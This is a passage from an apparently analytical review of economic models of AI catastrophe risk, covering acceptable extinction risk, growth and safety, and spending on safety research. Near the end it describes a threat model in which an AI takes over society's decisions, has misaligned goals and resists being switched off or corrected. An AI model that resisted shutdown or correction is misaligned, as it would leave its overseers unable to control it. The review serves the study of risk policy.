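| The same, with diminishing returns to life-years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

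In the last version, people launch once the danger has fallen to between 18 and 21 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, they launch immediately.

The doubling in quality is impossible under Jones's utility function when γ is 2, because the best possible year is then only a sixth better than a year of average American life today. That smaller improvement lowers the cutoff from 72 percent to 52 percent. Curvature therefore still matters in Bostrom's setting, but even a planner who expected no improvement in quality would accept a risk of up to 44 percent.

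Bostrom also finds that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. If success gave everyone 20 more years, someone with 10 years left would accept a 67 percent risk, and someone with 60 left only 25 percent. He notes that people may also disagree because of other factors, such as concern for their grandchildren or different beliefs about the danger. Olle Häggström, for example, writes in *Full speed ahead* that at 58 he worries AI may kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's argument abhorrent in present circumstances.

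Whose lives people count may also affect how much risk the world faces. An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), implies that taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that people who value only their own survival should accept more. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since it may persuade such people to deploy AGI.

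### Extra years may have a ceiling too

Unlike the value of consumption, the value of a longer life has no upper limit in these models, but only because they add up years of life one by one. Most people probably don't value years that way. As Bostrom remarks, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

To allow for this, he applies the standard curved utility function to life-years instead of consumption. The curvature parameter is separate from γ, and he sets it at 0.26, a typical value in health economics, so utility rises with the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double the rest of their life, which still seems high.

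When the prize is 1,400 years, the cutoff depends heavily on this parameter. Without discounting or better quality of life, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the cutoff only from 97 to 93 percent. But if someone would accept at most a 10 percent chance of death to double their remaining years, the same type of function implies a curvature of about 0.85 and a cutoff of 42 percent. We can't tell from the available estimates which curvature is better, because they come from people who expect an ordinary lifespan.

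Bostrom considers an even stronger limit, the "full cup" view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, longer lives would hardly justify any risk for a young person who could expect to reach 70 anyway, though a better quality of life still might. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence against a full cup at 70, but little evidence about the value of living past 800.

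### When everyone dies at once

In Bostrom's first model, as in Jones's, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can be read as the expected fraction of people who die. Under this model, a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity would therefore be worthwhile if the remaining 3 percent lived for 1,400 years each, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. He doesn't endorse any policy on this basis, and his later models with diminishing returns would count against such an unequal outcome.

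For Jones's planner, who does count future generations, the equivalence relies on the model's assumption that population always grows in proportion to its current size. If a tenth of people die, every later generation is also a tenth smaller. A real population might recover. If it returned to its old path after 50 years, a 10 percent chance of extinction would be 1.6 times as bad as losing a tenth of the population, at an effective discount rate of 2 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would be about 20 times as bad. The difference is greatest for the patient planners whom Jones finds most willing to gamble.

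Another response is to make the planner averse to risking the whole population, much as γ above 1 makes people averse to risking their consumption. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, compares several versions in which AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year:

- Jones's original model gives a cutoff of 30 percent.
- Letting AI change population growth directly, instead of only through deaths, raises it to 52 percent.
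- If the planner values the logarithm of population, it is 36 percent.
- If the value of extra people falls faster still and has a ceiling, it is 8 percent.

harsimony's reason for the logarithm is that a planner who values population in direct proportion will accept any risk if the promised growth is fast enough. Repeated often, such choices lead to ruin: ten gambles with a 50 percent risk leave about one chance in a thousand of survival.

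These cutoffs depend heavily on the starting population, which looks like a choice of units. In the logarithmic version, harsimony sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the planner values only growth, not the people already here. With γ = 2, a 3 percent discount rate and an immediate singularity, a recalculation gives a cutoff of 53 percent if the starting population is 1 and 10 percent if it is 8 billion. In the version with a ceiling, harsimony reports that the cutoff is 8 percent when the model uses today's actual population, however fast the population grows after AI.

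The choice of units matters because it decides what size of population is as bad as extinction. In Jones's example, doubling lifespans doubles the population from 8 to 16 billion. If the planner values the logarithm of population, the cutoff falls from 50 to 3 percent when a world with one person left is considered as bad as extinction, but only to 25 percent when a world with a billion people left is. This reference point strongly affects the answer, as ū does in the utility function for consumption, and there is even less evidence about where to put it than there is for ū.

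Valuing the logarithm of population also treats longer lives the same as extra people. In Jones's example the population doubles only because each person lives twice as long, yet the planner gives the added years little weight. A planner could instead value everyone's extra years in full and count extinction as a greater loss. Counting extinction twice as heavily lowers the cutoff for γ = 2 from 29 percent to 17 percent. The planner would have to count it about eight times as heavily to reach the 4.9 percent that Jones found without longer lives.

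## The view that growth makes society safer when preferences are curved enough

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the assumption that technological stagnation is safe. They argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total probability of catastrophe, even when it raises the danger for a while. Wealth makes society more willing to pay for safety, and if γ is above 1, this effect is strong enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. The curvature that leads Jones's planner to reject AI is therefore a reason to favor growth in this model.

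The equations and simulation come from the 7 December 2024 version. The growth rate at which total risk is lowest comes from a 23 December 2025 revision.

### Getting through danger quickly

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard H is the sum of δ(A) over all future years. Since technology keeps advancing and passes each level once, one can also add up the danger level by level. If technology advances by Ȧ (read "A-dot") per year, a small step dA takes dA/Ȧ years, so

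H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster through any range of levels does not change the dangers but shortens people's exposure to them.

Suppose humanity must pass through two dangerous levels before it reaches safety, spending 50 years at each. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year at the first and 0.3 percent at the second. The cumulative hazard H is then 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. At double speed, H falls to 0.1 and the chance to 9.5 percent. But for people alive now, the chance of catastrophe over the next 50 years rises from 4.9 to 9.5 percent, because the more dangerous level arrives after 25 years instead of 50. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can therefore justify slowing technology down, even though in this model slowing down can't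 improve the odds of long-run survival.

If technology stops advancing for good at any level where the hazard is positive, H grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

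"Certain" here means certain eventually. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. A temporary pause also adds much less risk than stagnation, because ten years at that hazard add at most one percentage point to the total. The pause may be worth it if people use the time well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes a benefit that the formula leaves out, which is that slowing down gives safety research more time to build up knowledge before each new capability arrives.

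If the hazard never falls fast enough to make H finite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, accepts a version of this reasoning. It argues that if growth is inevitable and always pushes risk in the same direction, but nobody knows which direction, one might as well speed growth up. A permanent acceleration can even make survival possible where it was impossible before. For example, if the hazard is 1/A, H is infinite when technology A grows linearly with time but finite when it grows with the square of time.

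### When only the dangerous technology speeds up

These results assume that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which safeguards improve at their own pace. Let the hazard be A·x, where A is dangerous technology and x falls as safeguards improve, with x = 1/(1+t)² after t years. If A grows as (1+t)^k, the cumulative hazard H is 1/(1−k) for k below 1 and infinite otherwise. The chance of survival is 37 percent if k is 0, 14 percent if k is one half, and zero if k is 1 or more, so faster growth in A only makes society less safe in this example.

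AI development could resemble this example. More computing power may speed up the training of stronger systems without speeding up efforts to understand them or pass laws. Gan observes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional and study only its speed. The regulator in his model also chooses a direction by moving computing power between capability and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that direction matters, and write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

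They answer the counterexample by arguing that safeguards depend on more than the passage of time, because people choose them and choose stronger ones as they get richer.

### From *Life and Growth* to the time of perils

Jones made the case for this effect of wealth in *Life and Growth* (2016), years before his work on AI. He pointed out that biomedical advances have improved health but also made weaponized anthrax possible. Researchers in his model can work on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, society moves researchers towards saving lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says such models are consistent with the data and suggest that, all else being equal, safety may deserve more weight than faster growth.

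Aschenbrenner applied the idea to human extinction in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). In his model, the risk of extinction at any given time rises with the total output of consumption goods and falls with the total output of safety goods. A poor society puts nearly everything into consumption, so growth makes it less safe. As people get richer, they value their lives more and shift resources into safety, which brings the risk back down. Over time the risk follows an inverted U, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. In *Securing posterity*, an essay in Works in Progress, he adds that people already sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago.

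Aschenbrenner's 2019 and 2020 drafts also describe a case in which growth doesn't make society safe. Suppose the output of consumption goods and the output of safety goods both double. If the hazard responds more strongly to consumption than to safety, it rises, and society must keep shifting effort towards safety to bring it back down. When this imbalance is large and additional research yields less and less, the shift can't keep pace. He concluded that it may then be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

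The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that the danger in this model comes from consumption, while people who worry about extinction mostly fear new technology. A recipe for a deadly virus is no less dangerous in a society that consumes little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model around technology, and they believe the new version withstands his criticism.

### How the planner chooses safety

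In the 2024 version, A is the most that society could consume if it ignored safety. The planner lets people consume a share x of this and gives up the rest, for instance by banning risky production or by paying for pandemic detection:

C = A·x

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the danger. For any fixed x, better technology makes the world more dangerous, as Thorstad wanted. Because β > 1, safety efforts have diminishing returns.

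The condition β > α carries much more weight. Replacing x with C/A gives

δ = δ̄ · C^β / A^(β−α)

The paper's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With these values, if technology doubles, the hazard doubles when people consume all the gains but halves when they keep consumption where it was and put all the new capacity into safety. The model assumes that a society can always more than offset the added danger from new technology by forgoing the extra consumption it makes possible.

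Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption that β exceeds α by considering what happens if it doesn't. In that case, the danger can't keep falling unless consumption shrinks towards zero, which would itself destroy civilization, and the speed of growth makes no difference to survival. This is a new form of the hopeless case from the early drafts. It explains why they set the case aside, but it isn't evidence that β exceeds α in reality. The assumption may well fail for a leaked pathogen design or an AI system that nobody can shut down, so their reply only partly answers Thorstad's objection.

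Now consider raising x by 1 percent. Consumption rises by 1 percent, which is worth 0.01·C·u′(C), or 0.01·C^(1−γ) with the standard utility function. The hazard rises by β percent, which costs 0.01·β·δ·V, where V is the value of humanity's future, meaning the discounted utility that the planner expects from now on. The planner balances the two when

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·V)

While society is poor, the gain from consuming more exceeds the cost even at x = 1. The planner therefore gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard grows α times as fast as technology. Eventually an extra 1 percent of consumption is no longer worth the danger it brings. From then on, the planner keeps x below 1 and the equation determines the hazard. What happens next depends on γ:

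- If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) falls towards zero as consumption grows, while V approaches a ceiling because utility has one. The hazard therefore falls towards zero.
- If γ is exactly 1, an extra 1 percent of consumption is always worth the same, and V grows in proportion to time. The hazard falls only as 1/t, so H is infinite. With α = 1, β = 2, and both growth and the discount rate at 2 percent, the chance of survival eventually halves each time the elapsed time doubles.
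- If γ is below 1, the value of an extra 1 percent of consumption and the value of the future grow at the same rate. The hazard settles at a constant level above zero, which makes catastrophe certain.

When γ is below 1, growth can shorten humanity's expected lifespan. With γ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, so humanity survives for another 200 years on average. If the economy instead stagnated with the hazard at 0.1 percent a year, the average would be 1,000 years.

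For γ above 1, the speed of the decline follows from substituting C = A·x into the planner's condition. Once V is close to its ceiling, x is proportional to A^(−(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1)). Putting this into the hazard function gives

δ proportional to A^((γ−1)(α−β)/(β+γ−1))

The exponent is negative because β exceeds α, and it matches the rate of decline that Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove in their first proposition. If technology grows exponentially, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and H is finite. This result holds at any positive discount rate, so it does not require the planner to have special concern for distant generations.

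### One path in numbers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a path with γ = 1.5, 2 percent annual growth and a 2 percent discount rate. The path can be read as starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose the remaining constants so that a year of life today is worth four years of consumption and the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change.

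They report a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, counting from today. Solving their equations for particular years gives these values:

| Year | Hazard per year | Share of potential consumption given up | Consumption (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.11% | 0 | 1 |
| 2049 | 0.18% | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2099 | 0.14% | 46% | 2.4 |
| 2149 | 0.11% | 71% | 3.5 |
| 2249 | 0.07% | 92% | 7.6 |
| 2349 | 0.04% | 97% | 17 |

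The hazard peaks around 2050 and takes another century to return to today's level. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years. The chance of catastrophe in the next century is roughly 14 percent, and more than half of the total hazard lies beyond 2150. By 2349, people consume 17 times as much as today, although they could consume 665 times as much.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the path with the 97 percent sacrifice as an illustration. They concede that it may be unappealing that nobody on this path gives up anything for safety until the hazard peaks. In reality, the world already makes some effort. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending specifically on existential risk at about $100 million a year as of 2020, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a great underestimate of the relevant total. A different hazard function for values of x near 1 would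 make the early years more realistic without changing the long run.

If technology leapt ahead by ten years today, society would skip ten years of the curve, which would lower H by 0.011 and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanently raising technology growth from 2 to 10 percent a year would help far more, giving a survival chance of about 92 percent under the same equations. The hazard would climb to 0.16 percent within roughly four years, then fall by about 2 percent a year. Part of the benefit arises because the planner anticipates a better future, which is more worth protecting, and so starts making sacrifices at a lower level of technology.

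In the single gamble, Jones's planner with γ = 1.5 would accept at most a 10 percent chance of extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth. Here, by contrast, the same growth reduces the chance of catastrophe from 35 to 8 percent, as long as the technology behind it adds no danger beyond what comes with each level of A.

Curvature affects how quickly safety arrives. Suppose the hazard starts to fall from 0.18 percent and follows the long-run formula, with α = 1, β = 2 and growth of 2 percent:

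| γ | Fall in the hazard per year | Chance of surviving from the peak onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 76% |
| 3 | 1% | 84% |

The table uses the same peak for every γ, although in the full model the peak would vary with γ. A γ just above 1 makes long-run survival possible but leaves it unlikely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also compare richer societies with more patient ones, since both give up more consumption for safety. In the long run of their simulation, doubling technology lowers x, the share of potential consumption that society keeps, by 34 percent, and halving the discount rate lowers it by 24 percent. But the new technology also adds danger, so the hazard falls by only 13 percent in the richer society, compared with 43 percent in the more patient one.

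Growth must also continue for a very long time. It needn't be exponential, but if technology grows only as t^k, survival requires

k > (β+γ−1) / ((β−α)(γ−1))

With the simulation's α and β, k must exceed 5 when γ is 1.5, and 2 when γ is 3. (The printed condition has α−β in the denominator, evidently a misprint, because it would make the threshold negative.) If technology ever reaches a limit, the hazard stops falling and catastrophe becomes certain even under the best policy. In Jones's model, by contrast, a limit on growth makes the planner less willing to accept the risk from AI.

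### If policy falls short

Everything after the simple model assumes that someone chooses x sensibly for the whole world. In a 2020 comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader posting as Buck relayed the researcher Carl Shulman's criticism that the model treats policy as a "global collective utility-maximizing decision" and so assumes away a central difficulty. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh argues that we should expect too little protection because each government hopes others will pay for safety that benefits everyone, and because future generations can't vote, bargain or buy insurance.

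Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional cost-benefit standards. But they think that slowing technology would lower total risk only if policy failures were both severe and lasting.

Suppose policy partly fails because governments act as if losing the future were only a tenth as bad as it is, as a country might if it counted only the harm to itself. In the simulation, they then start making sacrifices around 2130 instead of 2050. The hazard peaks at 0.9 percent a year, and the chance of survival drops from 65 to about 10 percent. The hazard still eventually falls at the same rate as before, and faster growth still lowers the total hazard, so the argument for growth holds.

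Acceleration raises the total risk only if safeguards depend more on the passage of time than on wealth, as in the counterexample with x = 1/(1+t)². International agreements, courts and the scientific understanding of AI may well work like this, since doubling income doesn't halve the time it takes to produce a treaty. The problem is worse if AI advances quickly, because the takeoff in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months, while the wealth effect in the simulation works over decades. Competition between developers may also prevent the public's preferences from affecting x at all.

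Growth lowers risk in this model largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner, so the argument doesn't support leaving AI unregulated. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating the use of risky technology.

### When the danger comes from advancing

The danger discussed so far has all been state risk. Jones's 2016 paper also contains a "Russian roulette" model of transition risk, in which each new discovery might end civilization. Bostrom compares this to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one. Drawing the same balls faster brings the danger forward but doesn't change the total risk.

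Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize the hazard function to allow for this:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

The new parameter ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the danger responds to the speed of progress. With x fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the danger of crossing any range of technology by 2^(ζ−1), so the danger falls by 29 percent if ζ is one half, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. Jones assumes ζ = 1 in *Life and Growth* and in his work on AI. A value of 2 would describe experiments that are more dangerous when many happen at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next.

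An active planner makes acceleration safer by responding to the added danger with more protection. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, doubling the speed lowers the danger of crossing each level by about a third if γ is 1.5 and by a fifth if γ is 2. It makes no difference if γ is 3 and raises the danger if γ is higher. So greater curvature weakens the case for acceleration here, although it strengthened the case under state risk. Each further cut in consumption hurts a planner with high γ much more than the last, so this planner cuts consumption less when faster progress raises the danger.

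Until society begins to make sacrifices, the planner's response offers no such protection, and acceleration raises the total risk if ζ is above 1. In the simulation, that period lasts until about 2050. Even afterwards, the result depends on one sacrifice protecting against several experiments at once. This is plausible for monitoring wastewater to detect new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the model as "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

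If all danger came from transitions, stopping growth would be safest. In Jones's roulette model, a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops. The December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper adds state risk and concludes that the growth rate which minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes their reasoning. If danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk. The safest rate is then finite, but above zero as long as there is any state risk.

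As an invented example, suppose the state risk is 0.1 percent a year and an advance in technology takes 50 years at 2 percent growth. State risk then adds 0.05 to H. Suppose also that the experiments along the way add 0.01, and that this amount rises in proportion to the growth rate. At 10 percent growth, the advance takes ten years, so state risk adds 0.01 and the experiments add 0.05. The total is 0.06 at both growth rates. It is lowest, at about 0.045, when growth is about 4.5 percent.

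If the experiments were five times as dangerous, 2 percent growth would already be the safest rate. Raising growth to 10 percent would increase the chance of catastrophe from 9.5 to 23 percent.

Below the safest rate, faster growth improves both incomes and the odds of survival, so Jones's dilemma arises only above it. Knowing that the safest rate is positive isn't enough to determine whether AI development is above or below it. That depends on how dangerous the world already is compared with the danger of training stronger systems, and on how much of the training danger comes from speed.

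## The view that the productivity of safety work sets the risk

Delaying AI or spending money on safety helps only if the extra time or money is used to make AI safer. Nobody has measured how much safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe. If it lowers the chance a lot, even a fairly reckless society could end up with a small risk at little cost. If it has almost no effect, even the most cautious planner can only accept the danger or refuse the technology.

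### How much to spend

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the US population. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so Jones asks whether a similar sacrifice would make sense to reduce the risk from AI.

In his model, a person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest. After T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

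u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where V is the utility of the life that remains after the danger has passed and β discounts it to the present. Future generations count for nothing in the main version. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, so

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

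s/(1 − s) = η · δ · Ṽ

Here Ṽ is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η measures productivity as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for Ṽ, Jones gets a share of about 1.8 percent.

To get exact results, he uses the earlier risk function with a floor, in which spending can remove at most half of the initial 1 percent risk. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. With γ = 2 and ten years before the danger arrives, he finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent.

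Jones also runs 10 million simulations in which the initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent and the other inputs vary widely. On average, society should spend 8.1 percent of GDP on safety work. In 65 percent of the runs it should spend at least 1 percent a year, and in 33 percent it should spend nothing, usually because the danger is small and safety work achieves little.

### Ten years of costs

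These shares are too high for a danger of 1 percent. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of income and lowers the chance of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life remaining after the decade at roughly 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of the cost.

The discrepancy arises because Jones counts the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. In his introduction, however, he spreads the cost out, converting a willingness to pay more than a year's GDP into 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades. The equations in the March 2025 version omit this step, and Jones presents the same results in his August slides.

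Charging for all ten years changes the answer for his main case to zero. With his other assumptions unchanged, the first dollar spent on safety buys 42 cents' worth of survival:

0.69 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 = 0.42

Here, 0.69 is the rate at which the first spending removes risk, 0.5 is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and 122 is the value of remaining life. By a rough calculation, society should then spend something on reducing the risk in about 15 percent of the simulated cases instead of 67 percent.

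Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds 2.4 percent. Because the omitted factor is ten, Jones's spending shares are correct for risks ten times as large as the ones he states. The 15.8 percent of GDP he gives for a 1 percent risk is right for a 10 percent risk, and the 8.3 percent he gives for a 0.5 percent risk is right for a 5 percent risk. The survey of AI researchers he cites has medians of 5 and 10 percent, so anyone who believes the survey can still accept his conclusion that society should spend a great deal.

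The table starts from a 10 percent risk and changes one input at a time. Jones reports the share only for γ = 2. The shares for γ = 1 and γ = 3 come from putting those values into his condition while holding the value of life fixed.

| Change | Spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 2) | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 9.3% |
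| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 3.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| γ = 1 | 18.0% | 6.4% |
| γ = 3 | 14.2% | 6.9% |

Changing the curvature parameter γ from 1 to 3 moves the remaining risk by half a percentage point, while plausible changes in productivity move it by several. Higher curvature reduces spending in this model because giving up a large share of income hurts more. Spending also isn't highest when safety work is most effective. If spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 80 percent of the removable danger, society can spend less than in the main case and still end up safer.

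Productivity also determines whether spending makes sense against a 1 percent risk. If safety work were ten times as effective as Jones assumes, spending a year's GDP on it would remove practically all of the removable danger, and the best amount to spend would be about 2 percent of GDP a year.

His formula may well understate the value of the first few billion dollars. It implies that productivity falls by half only after society has spent a full year's GDP, whereas in most research the cheapest and most promising projects come first. In his slides, Jones says it is easy to justify spending about $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of American GDP. That is roughly $300 per person, which would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. Whether any available project could do that is an empirical question outside the model. In an article for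 Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones doesn't claim to know exactly how much to spend.

Valuing future people has a much larger effect than changing γ. If the planner also counts one future generation that is the same size as today's population and has twice as much life ahead per person, the value of survival triples and the best share rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

### What a planner would pay for complete safety

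Growiec and Prettner leave the productivity of safety work out of their model. They ask how much a planner would give up to remove the danger entirely, and how much danger the planner would accept if nobody could remove it.

They first break the probability of doom into four steps. Transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the probability that nobody can correct the goals when they go wrong later. Then

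p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

All four probabilities are assumptions. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of them, so they chose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's estimates of the total. Setting every step at one half gives a total of 19 percent. The total is 15 percent if AI certainly arrives, takes over with probability 0.8, and then has a 10 percent chance of failing at each of the last two steps.

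These totals are similar, but the chance of a successful takeover followed by an economic boom is only 6 percent when every step has a probability of one half, compared with 65 percent in the other scenario. A planner deciding whether to build AI therefore needs to know more than the total probability of doom.

Growiec and Prettner derive the welfare results from growth rates, discount rates and γ, not from these guesses. Consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and at between 5 and 40 percent with one. The faster growth comes from a framework that Growiec and colleagues published in 2024. In that framework, human thinking limits production until software can replace it, after which output can grow as fast as computing power.

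The table uses growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent. The last column is a recalculation explained below.

| γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
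| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% |

Most of the fall from 45 percent to 0.28 percent comes from the scale on which Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, so the fall is weaker evidence that curvature matters than it looks. They set utility to zero at the minimum needed for survival, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If people consume $47,000 a year, they would need only $1 a year to survive.

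On that scale, a year of life is worth 11 years of consumption if γ is 1, about 430 if γ is 1.5, and 47,000 if γ is 2. In the evidence Jones uses, it is worth 4.5 to 6 years. The last column of the table adjusts the minimum so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every γ. A planner with γ = 1.5 then accepts a 16 percent chance of immediate extinction and no longer demands near-perfect safety, though curvature still matters a good deal.

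The same problem affects the cases in which the planner would never build transformative AI. In one, misaligned AI has a 0.003 percent chance of killing everyone immediately, and AI with good goals may still go wrong after 50 years. A planner with γ = 2 refuses to build it at every growth and discount rate that Growiec and Prettner try. The 0.003 percent risk alone is enough to make the planner refuse, because it exceeds the cutoff of about 0.001 percent. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, the cutoff would be far above 0.003 percent.

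In another case, the danger keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, and the planner refuses at both γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 unless the effect is almost zero. After the same adjustment, a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept a hazard that starts at 0.14 percent a year and reaches 0.9 percent after 50 years.

A planner with very low curvature may also refuse AI. If γ is 0.7 and the discount rate is 0.2 percent, even ordinary growth has infinite value as long as humanity survives. The planner then rejects any AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually, however rich it makes people first.

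Growiec and Prettner report how much consumption the planner would give up only for γ = 1, which they regard as the conservative case. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to avoid certain extinction in 100 years.

Such sacrifices are less extreme than they sound, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year. Someone who gives up 87.5 percent of it returns to today's standard of living in about seven years. After the adjustment to the value of life, the planner would still give up 80 percent with γ = 1 and about 91 percent with γ = 1.5.

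Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. But what people would pay for complete safety is only an upper limit on what safety research is worth. How much to spend also depends on how likely the research is to work. If it would do no good, the right amount is nothing, even if people would pay nearly everything for complete safety.

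Their argument is stronger on timing. They expect an AI that has taken over to resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals, so safety work has to succeed before the takeover. Money spent on it afterwards may have zero productivity.

### Promising both safety and speed

In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator's main problem is that this productivity is unknown. The regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling, and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline is there because a longer delay might let a rival country take the lead.

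A laboratory in his model divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and safety research. At full speed, it devotes 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to improving the models and 5 percent to safety. Computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very quickly.

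Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which lowers the hazard from every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) · e^(−S)

Gan calls state risk "state hazard" and transition risk "step hazard". The hazard halves whenever S rises by 0.69. Gan's central estimate is that a month of research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. He assumes that extra computing power has diminishing returns and that some learning needs none, so putting all computing power into safety would make knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast. This makes it hard to compensate for less time by adding computers.

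Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research can reduce the hazard. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. With everything devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate, or about 17 months in total. The deadline gives the laboratory 30 months, 12 more than full-speed development takes. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the central estimate, 30 months spent only on safety would not be enough.

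At a productivity of 0.57 times the central estimate, the laboratory would still have no time to develop AI, so Gan looks for a policy that allows both safety work and development. The laboratory first spends 12 months on safety alone. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and use the rest for safety. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central estimate. Gan's calculations don't show whether any policy could work between 0.57 and 0.69.

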